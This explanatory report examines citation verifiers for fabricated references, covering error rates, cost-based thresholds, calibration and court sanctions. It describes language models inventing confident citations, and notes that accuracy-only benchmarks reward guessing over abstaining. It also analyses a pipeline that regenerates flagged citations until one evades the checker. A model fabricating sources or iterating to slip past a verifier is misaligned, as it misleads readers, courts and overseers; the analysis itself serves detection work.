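# Should a citation verifier err toward flagging? The unequal costs of false alarms and missed fabrications in hallucination detection

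## What does a citation verifier decide, and how can it be wrong?

A citation verifier takes a reference from a manuscript or a chatbot's answer and either passes it or flags it as possibly fabricated. The verifier can be a program, a language model or a pipeline of several components. A fabricated citation names a source that does not exist, or gives invented identifying details for one that does. A grounded citation leads to a real source and identifies it correctly.

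Conferences started using such tools after invented references appeared in published papers. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) reports that GPTZero, a company that makes detection software, found fabricated citations in 53 of the 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. ICLR, a conference of similar standing, ran an automated reference checker on its 2026 submissions.

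### Why language models fabricate citations

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next word across a very large body of text. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue that pretraining alone pushes a model toward false specifics, even when the text contains no errors. A model can learn spelling and grammar because they recur throughout the text, but birthdays follow no pattern, so it has no basis for inferring a stranger's birthday it has seen once or never. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues prove that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should invent at least about a fifth of birthdays.

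A reference mixes both kinds of material. Its form (surname, initial, year, title, venue) recurs millions of times, but the fact that certain people wrote a particular article in 2019 may appear in only a handful of places. So a model can produce a perfectly formatted reference with the wrong content.

Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know", and to some extent it does. But most popular benchmarks mark answers simply right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses outscores one that abstains. Kalai and colleagues note an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but its error rate is above three quarters, while GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it declines to answer more often. An earlier experiment shows the effect on bibliographic facts. In *Why Language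 Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots, without web search, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. The chatbots gave three different titles, years and universities, and none of the titles or years was correct.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando and colleagues found internal representations that track whether a model knows a given entity. Manipulating these representations could make a chat model invent attributes of unknown entities that it would otherwise have refused to discuss. The representations may mislead a model when a famous researcher's name is attached to a nonexistent paper, though this is a guess.

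Models vary widely in how often they fabricate references. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for references in four fields. The share he could not confidently match to a database record ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These models were mostly small or cheap, so the rates are a poor guide to the best current systems.

A careful reader can spot some fabrications at a glance. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, describes a reference in a NeurIPS paper whose author is "Firstname Lastname". Others look entirely ordinary. Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Our Foundations*, reproduce this one from a 2025 computing-education paper:

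| | Reference as printed | The real paper |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Conversing with Copilot: Exploring Prompt Engineering for Solving CS1 Problems Using Natural Language | The same |
| Authors | Di Yang, Stuart MacNeil, Andrew Petersen | Three other people |
| Year | 2024 | 2023 |

Denny and colleagues found no record of the three listed authors publishing together. The second author's name looks like a garbled version of a well-known researcher's.

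### From reference to verdict

A verifier first finds the reference in the document and splits it into title, authors, venue, year, and any identifier such as a DOI (the permanent code that publishers register for an article). Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found that GROBID, a tool for parsing references, sometimes returned only about ten references from a paper that contained fifty. Parsing can also garble a title, which will then match nothing in later checks, making a real citation look invented.

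The verifier then looks up the reference. *CITECHECK* (Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) can start with the preprint server arXiv if the reference looks like an arXiv one. It then searches Crossref, where publishers register DOIs, followed by Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two broad indexes of scholarly work. If none of these yields a reliable match, it searches the web. The lookup takes about nine seconds per citation on average and thirteen for a wholly invented one, because the search for a paper that does not exist tends to reach the last stages.

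A failed lookup is weak evidence that a reference is fabricated. When Sakai and colleagues screened 17,842 papers from language-technology conferences, 2,950 had at least one reference without a close title match in the databases. The researchers checked these papers by hand and confirmed a fabricated reference in 295. The true number may be somewhat higher because they gave authors the benefit of the doubt, but most of the unmatched references had ordinary explanations, such as parsing errors.

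If the lookup does return a candidate, the verifier compares it with the reference. For titles, a common measure is

similarity = 1 − d / (length of the longer title),

where d is the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one title into the other. Sakai and colleagues treated anything below 0.9 as suspect. The Copilot reference would sail through that test with a similarity of 1, because its title is real. So would a hundred-character title in which someone had swapped one eight-letter word for another, since eight edits at most leave a similarity of at least 0.92.

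Checking identifiers alone works no better. Sakai and colleagues found another reference, on AI for language learning, whose link led to an unrelated paper about a text encoder. Kim and colleagues tested a baseline that checked only whether the DOI resolved, and it caught 22% of the bad entries in their benchmark.

So a verifier has to compare authors, year and venue as well, and these often differ for innocent reasons. A preprint can appear a year before the journal version. The database record may also be wrong. Denny and colleagues examined 828 references whose authors seemed not to match the publisher's records, and in 229 of them the printed paper was correct and the publisher's metadata was wrong.

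Many verifiers condense the comparison into a score. Naser used a weighted sum on a scale from 0 to 100:

match score = 100 × (0.6 × title similarity + 0.2 × author overlap + 0.2 × year agreement).

A score of 80 or more counted as a confirmed match, 65 to 79 as a probable one, and anything lower as a hallucination. The Copilot reference gets 60 points for its title and none for its authors. If it also gets none for a year that is off by one, its total is 60 and the verifier flags it. If the model had produced the right year, the total would have been 80, and the verifier would have confirmed the reference even though all three authors were wrong.

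Other designs avoid fixed weights. Khajavi and colleagues have a language model compare the reference with the retrieved record and assign a score from 0 to 10. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a pass-or-fail rule for the final comparison instead of a graded score. It tolerates some differences in name formats and preprint dates, but labels a citation fake if any field has a real mismatch.

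Finally, the verifier compares the score with one or more thresholds to reach a verdict. Khajavi and colleagues tried thresholds in steps of 0.25 on 190 citations set aside for tuning and kept the pair that classified them best. Citations scoring 7.25 or more are classified as accurate, those below 1.25 as fabricated, and those in between as real papers cited with wrong details. Researchers and conferences disagree about whether to count this middle group as fabricated. Some verifiers can also return an unresolved verdict, which leaves the citation for a person to check. The tool Kim and colleagues developed alongside their benchmark does this for about 14% of entries.

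These checks establish only that a source exists and that the reference identifies it correctly. The source may still fail to support the sentence that cites it. Bibliographic records are enough to check existence, but checking support requires the text of the source and a judgement about what it means. A system that checks existence well may not attempt to check support at all, and both Kim and colleagues and Khajavi and colleagues address only existence and bibliographic accuracy.

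### Four outcomes and four rates

Take 1,000 references, 20 of them fabricated, and a verifier that flags 67:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | 18 (caught) | 2 (misses) | 20 |
| Grounded | 49 (false alarms) | 931 (rightly passed) | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

A miss is a fabricated citation that the verifier passes. A false alarm is a grounded citation that it flags. Four rates describe the table:

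- Prevalence is the share of all checked citations that are fabricated: 20 / 1,000 = 2%. Kim and colleagues use about this figure as realistic for a conference.
- The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of fabricated citations that the verifier flags: 18 / 20 = 90%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of grounded citations that it flags: 49 / 980 = 5%.
- Precision is the share of flags that fall on fabricated citations: 18 / 67, or about 27%.

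The false-positive rate is the share of grounded citations that are flagged, and precision is the share of flags that are correct. People easily confuse the two and take a false-positive rate of 5% to mean that one flag in twenty is wrong. In this table, the rate is 5% but almost three in four flags are wrong.

Shi and colleagues report real results that fit the same kind of table. They collected 3,356 references from actual manuscripts and scholarly records, 467 of them fake by their criteria. Their own system caught 444 of the fakes and missed 23, and it raised false alarms on 149 of the 2,889 genuine references. Its detection rate of 95% and false-positive rate of 5.2% are close to those in the invented example. Its precision, however, was 75%, largely because fakes made up 14% of the collection, compared with 2% in the invented example.

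Papers differ on which result they call positive. In this report, a flag is the positive result, just as a medical test is positive when it finds the disease. A false alarm is therefore a false positive and a miss is a false negative, which is also how Shi and colleagues and Kim and colleagues use the terms. Some papers instead treat "valid" or "supported" as the positive class, so a fabricated citation that the verifier accepts is a false positive and a false alarm is a false negative. Kalai and colleagues, for example, mark valid outputs with a plus and errors with a minus.

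Naser reports a "false-negative rate" based on 75 citations classified as hallucinated, 8 of which proved to be real. With a flag as the positive class, those eight are false positives. The ratio 8 / 75 corresponds to a precision of about 89% in that sample. It is not a false-positive rate as defined above, because it divides by the number of flags. Anyone comparing error rates across papers has to check both the positive class and the denominator.

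### Moving the threshold

Suppose a verifier gives each citation an estimated probability of fabrication and flags every citation that scores above the threshold. Ten invented cases are enough to show what happens when the threshold moves:

| Score | Citation | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | No such title anywhere | Fabricated |
| 0.80 | Link leads to an unrelated paper | Fabricated |
| 0.60 | Old workshop paper, missing from the databases | Grounded |
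| 0.45 | Real title, invented authors | Fabricated |
| 0.30 | Preprint, cited with the journal's year | Grounded |
| 0.15 | Author's name transliterated differently | Grounded |
| 0.12 | One word away from a real title | Fabricated |
| 0.05 | Abbreviated venue | Grounded |
| 0.02 | Full match | Grounded |
| 0.01 | Full match | Grounded |

At a threshold of 0.7, the verifier flags two of the four fabricated citations and none of the six grounded ones. At 0.4, it catches a third fabrication and raises its first false alarm, on the old workshop paper. At 0.1, it catches all four fabrications but also flags three grounded citations. Lowering the threshold can only add flags, so it never increases misses or reduces false alarms. Each threshold gives the verifier one operating point, which is its detection rate paired with its false-positive rate: 50% and 0% at 0.7, 75% and 17% at 0.4, and 100%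 and 50% at 0.1.

Naser's data show the same trade-off. On that scale, higher scores mean better matches, so raising the cut-off flags more citations. A second model with web search classified 71 of 75 sampled citations scoring from 65 to 79 as real. A cut-off of 80 flags all 75, producing 71 false alarms to catch at most four fabrications. A cut-off of 65 passes all 75 and misses any fabrications among the other four. The fabrication rates of 11.4% to 56.8% are based on the cut-off of 80, so they count some real papers as fabricated.

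A verifier that returns only a verdict also has an operating point, even if nobody chose it. Kim and colleagues gave four language models the same 150 entries under four differently worded prompts, and the wording alone moved a model's false-positive rate by 10 to 37 percentage points. Differences between models can be larger. On their main test, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 90.6% of the bad entries and flagged 15.4% of the valid ones, while DeepSeek-V3.2 caught 91.1% and flagged 70.2%. Because the detection rates are nearly equal, the gap in false positives probably reflects how well each model separates bad entries from valid ones much more than where its implicit threshold lies.

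## Why is passing a fabricated citation usually the worse error?

Lowering a verifier's threshold trades misses for false alarms, so the right setting depends on what each error costs. The case for flagging when in doubt usually rests on four claims:

1. A false alarm is visible at once, and a short check undoes it.
2. A miss is silent, so nobody looks at the citation again.
3. The harm of a miss falls on people who had no part in it, and it spreads when others copy the citation.
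4. Users treat a passed citation as one that somebody has checked.

These claims rest on a lot of evidence about what happens to fabricated citations once they get through, but much less about how people respond when a verifier passes a citation.

### Can a short check undo a false alarm?

Suppose a verifier flags an old workshop paper that is real but missing from the databases. The author who cited it opens the copy they read while writing and dismisses the flag. This takes a few minutes and leaves nothing false in the record. An author can sometimes settle a correct flag just as fast. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, by Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, lists fabricated references. One team whose paper was listed replied with the reference they had meant to give, which had a different title and year.

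A few minutes per flag adds up when one team has to check them all. Sakai and colleagues started their hand check with 4,104 suspect references, which would take up to 342 hours at an assumed five minutes each.

The person who sees a flag also has to take it seriously. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger sued an airline over a knee injury, and in March 2023 his lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers, Steven Schwartz, had looked up an invented decision called *Varghese* and could not find it. His failed search was in effect a correct flag, but he treated it as a false alarm and put the decision before the court anyway. According to Judge Castel's opinion in the case, Schwartz assumed that ChatGPT had found the decisions somewhere and that they might be unpublished or hard to access.

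### Who looks again after a pass?

The best evidence that missed fabrications stay hidden comes from science. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from arXiv, bioRxiv (biology preprints), SSRN (social science) and PubMed Central (published biomedical articles).

They first searched for each title in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and matched 95.1% of the references. A language model then removed entries that did not look like academic references, which cut the unmatched share to 2.33%. Better title extraction lowered it to 1.54%, and a Google Scholar search found some of the rest.

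Even after all this, an unmatched reference could be a real one with a mangled title. So Zhao and colleagues did not try to judge references one by one. The unmatched share had been fairly stable until late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and they took that level as the ordinary error rate of their method. They attributed the excess above it to fabrication. By August 2025 the excess had reached these levels:

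| Collection | Estimated share of references that are fabricated | Estimated number in that month |
|---|---|---|
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |

Assuming the trends held until December, Zhao and colleagues estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 fabricated citations in 2025. The true number is probably higher, because the method detects only titles that do not exist. It would miss the Copilot reference, which has a real title but invented authors.

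Most of these citations got past moderators and journals. Zhao and colleagues also examined 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected. Fabricated references were about 4.5 times as common in these as in accepted manuscripts, but an estimated 78.8% of fabricated citations passed moderation. The researchers then compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with their published versions and found that 85.3% of the fabricated references remained.

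Neither percentage is a verifier's miss rate. arXiv does not design its moderation to audit reference lists, and many journal referees probably never look up a reference either. So if a verifier passes a fabricated citation, later checks probably won't catch it.

The fabrications are also spread thinly across papers. On arXiv, the share of papers with no match for up to a tenth of their references rose by 3.6 percentage points over the period, while the share with no match for at least half rose by 0.1 points. Readers would get suspicious if they could not find half the references, but they have little reason to check a list of forty that contains one bad entry.

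Most readers will miss a single fabricated quotation, since even opposing lawyers, who are paid to find weaknesses, can miss many in one brief. In *Mata*, the airline's lawyers reported two weeks after the filing that they could not locate most of the cases. But in *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeal decided in 2025, the plaintiff's lawyer had used ChatGPT and other tools to improve his briefs, and 21 of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief were fabricated. LawNext's *A New Wrinkle in AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) quotes the court as finding that the opposing lawyers had apparently noticed nothing until the court raised the matter. The court fined the plaintiff's lawyer $10,000 but refused to award his opponents their fees because they had not reported the fabrications.

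### Who bears the harm?

Castel's order in *Mata* lists the harms of invented precedents. The opposing party spends time and money exposing them, and the court loses time for other cases. The client may lose arguments that real precedents would have supported. Fake opinions may damage the reputations of the judges named on them, and a future litigant could defy a genuine ruling by pretending to doubt that it is real. Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to notify each judge ChatGPT had named as the author of a fake opinion, as LawNext's *Court Imposes Sanctions on Lawyers Who Filed Bogus Cases* (2023) reports.

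Some fabricated citations have ended up in rulings. Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris who keeps a database of court decisions about AI-fabricated material, records two examples from spring 2026. In *Payne v. State*, Georgia's Supreme Court vacated a trial court's order; Charlotin lists both the prosecutor and the judge as sources of the bad citations. A Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on authorities that did not exist. In cases like these, parties who never used a chatbot may have to argue the matter again.

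Fee awards give a rough idea of what opponents spend. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Before This Court, Artificial Intelligence Is Optional. Actual Intelligence Is Mandatory* (2025) describes an Oklahoma case, *Mattox v. Product Innovations Research*, with eleven defective filings. The court imposed $6,000 in penalties and ordered the lawyers to pay more than $23,000 towards the other side's fees.

Several awards in 2026 were larger. A court ordered an Alabama lawyer to pay $55,597 for the time his opponents spent on his misstatements of law, which included AI fabrications, according to the order reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). A New York judge ended a case because of false AI citations and then ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them, as reported in Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

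A federal appeals court fined two Tennessee lawyers $15,000 each for more than two dozen fake or misrepresented citations, and ordered them to pay their opponents' fees and double costs. LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) notes that the court did not expressly find that AI had produced the citations.

These are the expensive cases. Hicks (2026) points out in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the decisions in Charlotin's database involve people representing themselves. Many of those people received only a warning.

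### How common are the court cases?

Charlotin had counted 712 decisions by late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 23 November 2026 the count was 2,334. New cases have slowed, however. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the slowdown mostly to better AI models and tools. He does not regard fabricated citations as a major problem for the courts, and told Robert that there are not that many cases, "all things considered".

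This is a fair objection to anyone who treats every miss as a disaster. More than two thousand decisions from dozens of countries is a small fraction of what courts handle. But the database covers only cases where a court noticed the problem and wrote about it, so it omits the fabrications nobody noticed, which matter most to the argument. A similar decline may also have occurred in science without anyone having measured it yet, since the data in the audit by Zhao and colleagues end in August 2025, when fabrications were still increasing.

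### How do fabricated citations spread?

Fabricated citations are easily copied, even by people who know they are fake. When Schwartz's lawyers responded to the court's threat of sanctions in *Mata*, the first version of their brief accidentally listed three of the fake cases in its table of authorities, even though the whole brief was about those cases being fake. The lawyers caught the mistake themselves.

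Researchers often copy references from Google Scholar or a reference manager without opening the paper. Sakai and colleagues found a Google Scholar entry for a nonexistent 2024 paper on "distraction-based attack prompts", which at least one other paper cites. They also traced a wrong arXiv identifier for a real paper into hundreds of later citations. So an author can include a fabricated reference without using a language model.

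Fabricated citations that spread also make later verification harder, and false alarms have no comparable effect. Zhao and colleagues report a growing number of Google Scholar entries that correspond to no real publication but already appear as references in several papers. Their own method accepts a reference if Google Scholar returns a clear match, or if there is consistent evidence that several papers have cited a work with that title. The second condition is sensible because many real but obscure works leave no other trace, but it also lets the method accept a fabrication once enough papers have copied it.

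Zhao and colleagues also suggest that future language models could train on papers containing fabricated citations and learn to repeat them. This is plausible, but they did not measure it.

### Do users treat a pass as a check?

The evidence that a verifier's pass would discourage further checking is indirect. Peter LoDuca, the lawyer who signed the *Mata* brief, had not read any of the decisions it cited. He reviewed it for style and trusted the research because Schwartz, a colleague of more than twenty-five years, had done it. Schwartz had trusted a chatbot. In *Mattox*, the judge wrote that the filings "were trusted, but never verified". People in these cases skipped a check because they believed the source was reliable. A verifier's pass could easily have the same effect, but neither LoDuca nor Schwartz was relying on a verifier, so their behavior doesn't test this.

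The effect of a missed fabrication also depends on what the user would have done without the verifier. If the user never checks references, the fabrication would have gone through anyway. But an editor who used to look up every reference, and now looks up only the flagged ones, would have caught it without the verifier. The argument for flagging when in doubt is therefore stronger for verifiers that replace human checking than for those that add a check where there was none.

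### What is the cost ratio?

The cost ratio, R, is the cost of one miss divided by the cost of one false alarm. It determines where the threshold should be, so even a rough estimate of R would be useful.

Take a lawyer who bills $300 an hour and needs ten minutes to clear a flagged case. Both numbers are assumptions. A false alarm then costs $50, and the $23,000 in fees from *Mattox* would pay for 460 of them. R is nowhere near 460, though, because most misses never lead to a bill like that:

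| Share of misses that lead to a $23,000 bill | Average cost of a miss | R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $2,300 | 46 |
| 1 in 100 | $230 | 4.6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $23 | 0.46 |

In the last row, false alarms are the costlier error. The table leaves out fines, damage to reputations and rulings that rest on fake authorities, and including them would raise R. It also assigns the whole bill to a single miss, although the *Mattox* filings contained many errors, and dividing the bill among them would lower R. The answer depends mostly on the share of misses that anyone discovers and litigates, which is unknown.

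A fabricated citation in a scientific paper usually wastes other people's time rather than their money. Suppose an author clears a false alarm in five minutes, while a reader spends fifteen looking for a nonexistent paper before giving up. One such reader makes R equal to 3, and ten make it 30. If nobody looks up the reference, the miss does almost no harm, and there must be many references like that. R is therefore an average over many harmless misses and a few very harmful ones.

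The author spends the five minutes on a false alarm, while most of the harm from a missed fabrication falls on strangers. Authors who choose a flagging threshold to suit themselves will therefore tend to set it too high, which is a reason to let a journal or a court choose it instead. But an institution can also penalise authors over a false alarm, which harms them far more than losing five minutes.

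### GPTZero's policy

GPTZero has chosen to err toward flagging. In January 2026, Shmatko and colleagues at the company wrote that its Hallucination Check tool catches 99 out of 100 flawed citations. The tool flags any citation it cannot find online, which they acknowledge raises its false-positive rate. They add that archival documents and unpublished works may have no online match, and recommend that a person confirm each flag.

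The 99% is a vendor's claim about its own product. Shmatko and colleagues do not give the false-positive rate, and without it we can learn little from the claim, since a tool that flagged every citation would catch 100%. It is also unclear which errors the 99% covers, because the article elsewhere distinguishes "flawed" citations, which have ordinary slips such as a missing author, from "hallucinated" ones.

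The policy makes sense if a person actually checks each flag and R is large. But a rule that flags whatever is not online will pass a fabrication that is listed online, such as the nonexistent paper with its own Google Scholar entry, and a lower threshold cannot fix this. To catch such cases, the tool has to look for the paper itself rather than just a listing.

### What if a program replaces the flagged citations?

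False alarms are cheapest when no person has to deal with them. Imagine a program that drafts a text with references, runs a verifier on each one, and replaces whatever the verifier flags. Suppose that 20% of the drafted citations are fabricated, and that the verifier has a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10%. Out of 1,000 drafted citations:

| | Flagged and replaced | Passed | Total |
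|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Grounded | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

Of the 740 passed citations, 20 are fabricated, or about 2.7%. To reach that rate, the program threw away 80 good citations and had to replace them. If the replacements are fabricated as often as the original citations, and the verifier judges them equally well, the fabrication rate in the finished text is also about 2.7%.

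In this setting, it is worth flagging even more. Suppose a lower threshold raises the detection rate to 98% and the false-positive rate to 30%. The verifier now passes 4 fabricated citations and 560 grounded ones, so only 0.7% of the citations it passes are fabricated. The program has to draft about 1.8 citations for each one it keeps, up from 1.35. Clearing 240 false alarms would be tedious for a person, but a program needs only a little more computing time to handle them. Some quality is lost because a discarded source may have been the best one for the claim, and obscure works missing from the databases will be wrongly discarded most often.

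The calculation assumes that every replacement is a fresh draw with the same 20% chance of being fabricated. That is probably too optimistic. A language model tends to fabricate where it knows no suitable source, and it may still know none on the second attempt. Take the extreme case, with the original verifier. For 200 of the 1,000 claims, every citation the model drafts is fabricated, and for the other 800 every draft is grounded. The first round looks exactly as before, with 2.7% fabricated. Then the program tries again wherever it met a flag:

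| Rounds | Fabricated citations accepted | Grounded citations accepted | Fabricated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 720 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 38 | 792 | 4.6% |
| 5 | 82 | 800 | 9.3% |
| 10 | 130 | 800 | 14.0% |
| No limit | 200 | 800 | 20.0% |

Nearly all the grounded citations pass within two rounds, so almost everything that passes later is fabricated. With unlimited attempts, the result is the same as with no verifier, except that every citation is now marked as having passed.

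The fabrications that survive are also all of types the verifier cannot detect, so running it again over the finished text will find nothing. If it compares only titles, for example, the program will keep generating citations until one happens to pair a real title with invented authors. A program that is given the reason for each rejection could produce such a citation sooner.

Limiting the number of attempts helps a lot. If the program stops after two, it leaves 170 of the 1,000 claims without a citation, including 162 for which the model could produce only fabricated citations.

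## How do the two costs determine the threshold?

When a program replaces the flagged citations, false alarms do almost no harm, so the verifier can flag freely. Once a person has to deal with the flags, the verifier needs a threshold that balances false alarms against missed fabrications.

Suppose a verifier estimates that a citation has a probability p of being fabricated, and assume for now that only errors cost anything. Passing the citation leads to a miss with probability p. Flagging it leads to a false alarm with probability 1 − p. So flagging is cheaper on average when

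p × (cost of a miss) > (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm).

Dividing both sides by the cost of a false alarm gives p × R > 1 − p. Adding p to both sides gives p × (1 + R) > 1, so the verifier should

flag when p > 1 / (1 + R).

| R | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0.1 |
| 49 | 0.02 |

With R = 9, the verifier should flag a citation that is 85% likely to be grounded. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) makes the same point about banks, which can sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

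In the earlier made-up example of ten citations, if each false alarm has a cost of 1 and each miss a cost of 9, a threshold of 0.7 gives a total cost of 18 (two misses). A threshold of 0.4 gives 10 (one miss and one false alarm), and 0.1, the value from the formula, gives 3 (three false alarms).

Uncertainty about R makes the threshold uncertain too. For the lawyer whose misses sometimes led to a $23,000 bill, R was 46, 4.6 or 0.46, depending on how often a miss led to the bill. The corresponding thresholds are 2%, 18% and 68%.

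Elkan's version is more general because it gives all four outcomes a cost. Write m for a miss, f for a false alarm, c for catching a fabrication and g for rightly passing a grounded citation. Then

threshold = (f − g) / ((f − g) + (m − c)).

If c and g are zero, this reduces to 1 / (1 + R). The formula assumes that each error costs more than the correct decision it replaces. If catching a fabrication cost more than missing it, flagging anything would be pointless.

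Multiplying all four costs by the same number, or adding the same amount to each, leaves the threshold unchanged. We can count in minutes or dollars, as long as we measure all four costs from the same starting point. Elkan uses a well-known set of German loan data to show how easy it is to mix starting points. In its cost table, refusing a good customer costs the bank 1 and refusing a bad one costs 0. But a refused loan has the same effect on the bank's cash either way, so the two entries should be equal. It is easy to make the same mistake with citations, because the simple formula assigns no cost to a correct flag, although somebody has to look into it just as they would a false alarm.

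### What if a person checks every flag?

Let r be the cost of checking one flag, and s the share of flagged fabrications that the checker recognises. The checker wrongly clears the rest, and they do as much harm as if the verifier had passed them. Assume also that the checker never removes a grounded citation. The average costs are:

| | Fabricated | Grounded |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | r + (1 − s) × m | r |
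| Passed | m | 0 |

A flag costs r whatever the truth turns out to be, and it saves s × m if the citation is fabricated. So the verifier should flag when p × s × m > r, or

flag when p > r / (s × m).

Putting the four entries into Elkan's formula gives the same result.

Suppose a journal takes 5 minutes to check a flagged citation, and a missed fabrication wastes 15 minutes for each of ten readers, so m is 150 minutes. If the checker recognises 80% of flagged fabrications, the threshold is 5 / (0.8 × 150), or about 4.2%. The verifier should flag a citation with a 10% chance of being fabricated, because the average loss is 15 minutes if it passes the citation and 8 minutes if it flags it. Those 8 minutes are 5 for the check and 3 for the chance that the checker clears a fabrication. At a 2% chance, passing the citation would lose 3 minutes on average and flagging it 5.6, so the verifier should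 pass it.

If the checker recognises only 40% of flagged fabrications, the threshold doubles to 8.3%. The verifier should therefore flag fewer citations when the checker is less reliable, which matters if checkers grow careless as alarms become more frequent. If only one reader looks for the paper, m falls to 15 minutes and the threshold rises to 42%, even with the better checker.

When a miss costs far more than a check, the two formulas nearly agree. If a miss costs 49 times as much and the checker recognises every fabrication, the simple formula gives a threshold of 2%, and the formula that includes checking costs gives 2.04%. They differ more when the costs are close. If a check costs as much as a miss, the simple formula gives a threshold of 50%, but with checking costs included the verifier should never flag, because checking even a certain fabrication costs as much as missing it.

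In *Removable Defects*, Qian (2026) analyses a similar choice for an AI system that can either do a task or hand it to someone else. Handing it over costs the same whether or not the system would have failed. Qian traces the rule for such choices to Chow's work on the "reject option" in 1957 and 1970, and calls the threshold "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant". If the stakes rise, the threshold should fall, even if the detector hasn't changed. A verifier with a fixed threshold can't make that adjustment.

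The stakes can also differ between cases. In Elkan's card example, refusing a fraudulent payment gains the bank $20, and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 in annoyance. Approving a legitimate payment earns the bank 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. The bank should then refuse a $200 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 10%, and a $2,000 payment if it is above about 3%. Similarly, a verifier could use a lower threshold for the precedent on which a legal argument rests than for the fifth citation in a background paragraph. It would need some way to tell how much each citation matters, and mistakes there would apply the low threshold to the wrong citations.

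The formula also assumes that reviewers have time to check every flagged citation. Kim and colleagues say the operating point depends on prevalence, the cost ratio, and reviewer capacity. Suppose the 4.2% threshold produces 1,500 flags, which would take 125 hours to check, and the journal has only 50 hours. It should then check the 600 citations with the highest scores, which effectively raises the threshold.

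### Why do the scores have to be calibrated?

Both formulas compare a score with a probability, so they work only if the score is a calibrated probability. For example, about 20% of the citations scored 0.2 should be fabricated. Many verifiers compute weighted match scores, which are not probabilities until someone has compared them with labelled examples.

Inaccurate scores can lead to the worse decision. Suppose R = 9, the threshold is 0.1, and 1,000 citations score 0.05 but 20% of them are fabricated. The verifier passes them all, and the 200 misses are as bad as 1,800 false alarms. Flagging them all would have caused only 800. Now suppose another 1,000 citations score 0.15 but only 3% are fabricated. The verifier flags them all and raises 970 false alarms, while passing them would have caused 30 misses, equivalent to 270 false alarms.

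Using a miscalibrated score has the same effect as unintentionally choosing a different R. If 30% of the citations scored 0.1 are fabricated, a threshold of 0.1 acts as a threshold of 0.3, which would be right for an R of about 2.3. Nobody will notice the change without checking the scores against which citations are actually fabricated.

The usual test sorts labelled examples into bins by score and compares each bin's average score with what actually happened. Kim and colleagues apply it to the confidence that a verifier attaches to its verdicts. They use ten bins of equal width and compute the expected calibration error:

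ECE = the sum over bins of (share of verdicts in the bin) × |share correct − average confidence|.

Suppose 60% of verdicts have an average confidence of 0.95 and are right 90% of the time, while the other 40% have an average confidence of 0.75 and are right 60% of the time. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.09. Kim and colleagues treat a value below 0.05 as excellent and one above 0.2 as unreliable. In their tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.041, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.052, GPT-5.1 scored 0.190 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.316. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.297 despite having the lowest false-positive rate of the language models, so a verifier that rarely raises false alarms may still give unreliable probabilities.

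A low calibration error measured with ten equal bins is only limited evidence that a verifier's probabilities are accurate near a low threshold. Passes with 91% and 99% confidence land in the same bin, although their fabrication probabilities, 9% and 1%, fall on opposite sides of a 2% threshold. A verifier used at such a threshold needs a finer test in that range, with enough labelled citations to measure frequencies of one or two percent.

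No threshold can separate correct verdicts from incorrect ones when a model's confidence is nearly the same for both. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B each had a median confidence of 0.95 whether they were right or wrong, and their mean confidence was only 0.001 and 0.008 higher for correct verdicts, respectively.

Other scores are miscalibrated but still put citations in roughly the right order. Elkan describes this pattern in naive Bayes classifiers, simple statistical models whose probabilities tend to be far too close to 0 or 1. He recommends experimenting to find the raw score that corresponds to the desired probability. If 10% of citations with a raw score near 0.6 are fabricated, 0.6 is the threshold for R = 9.

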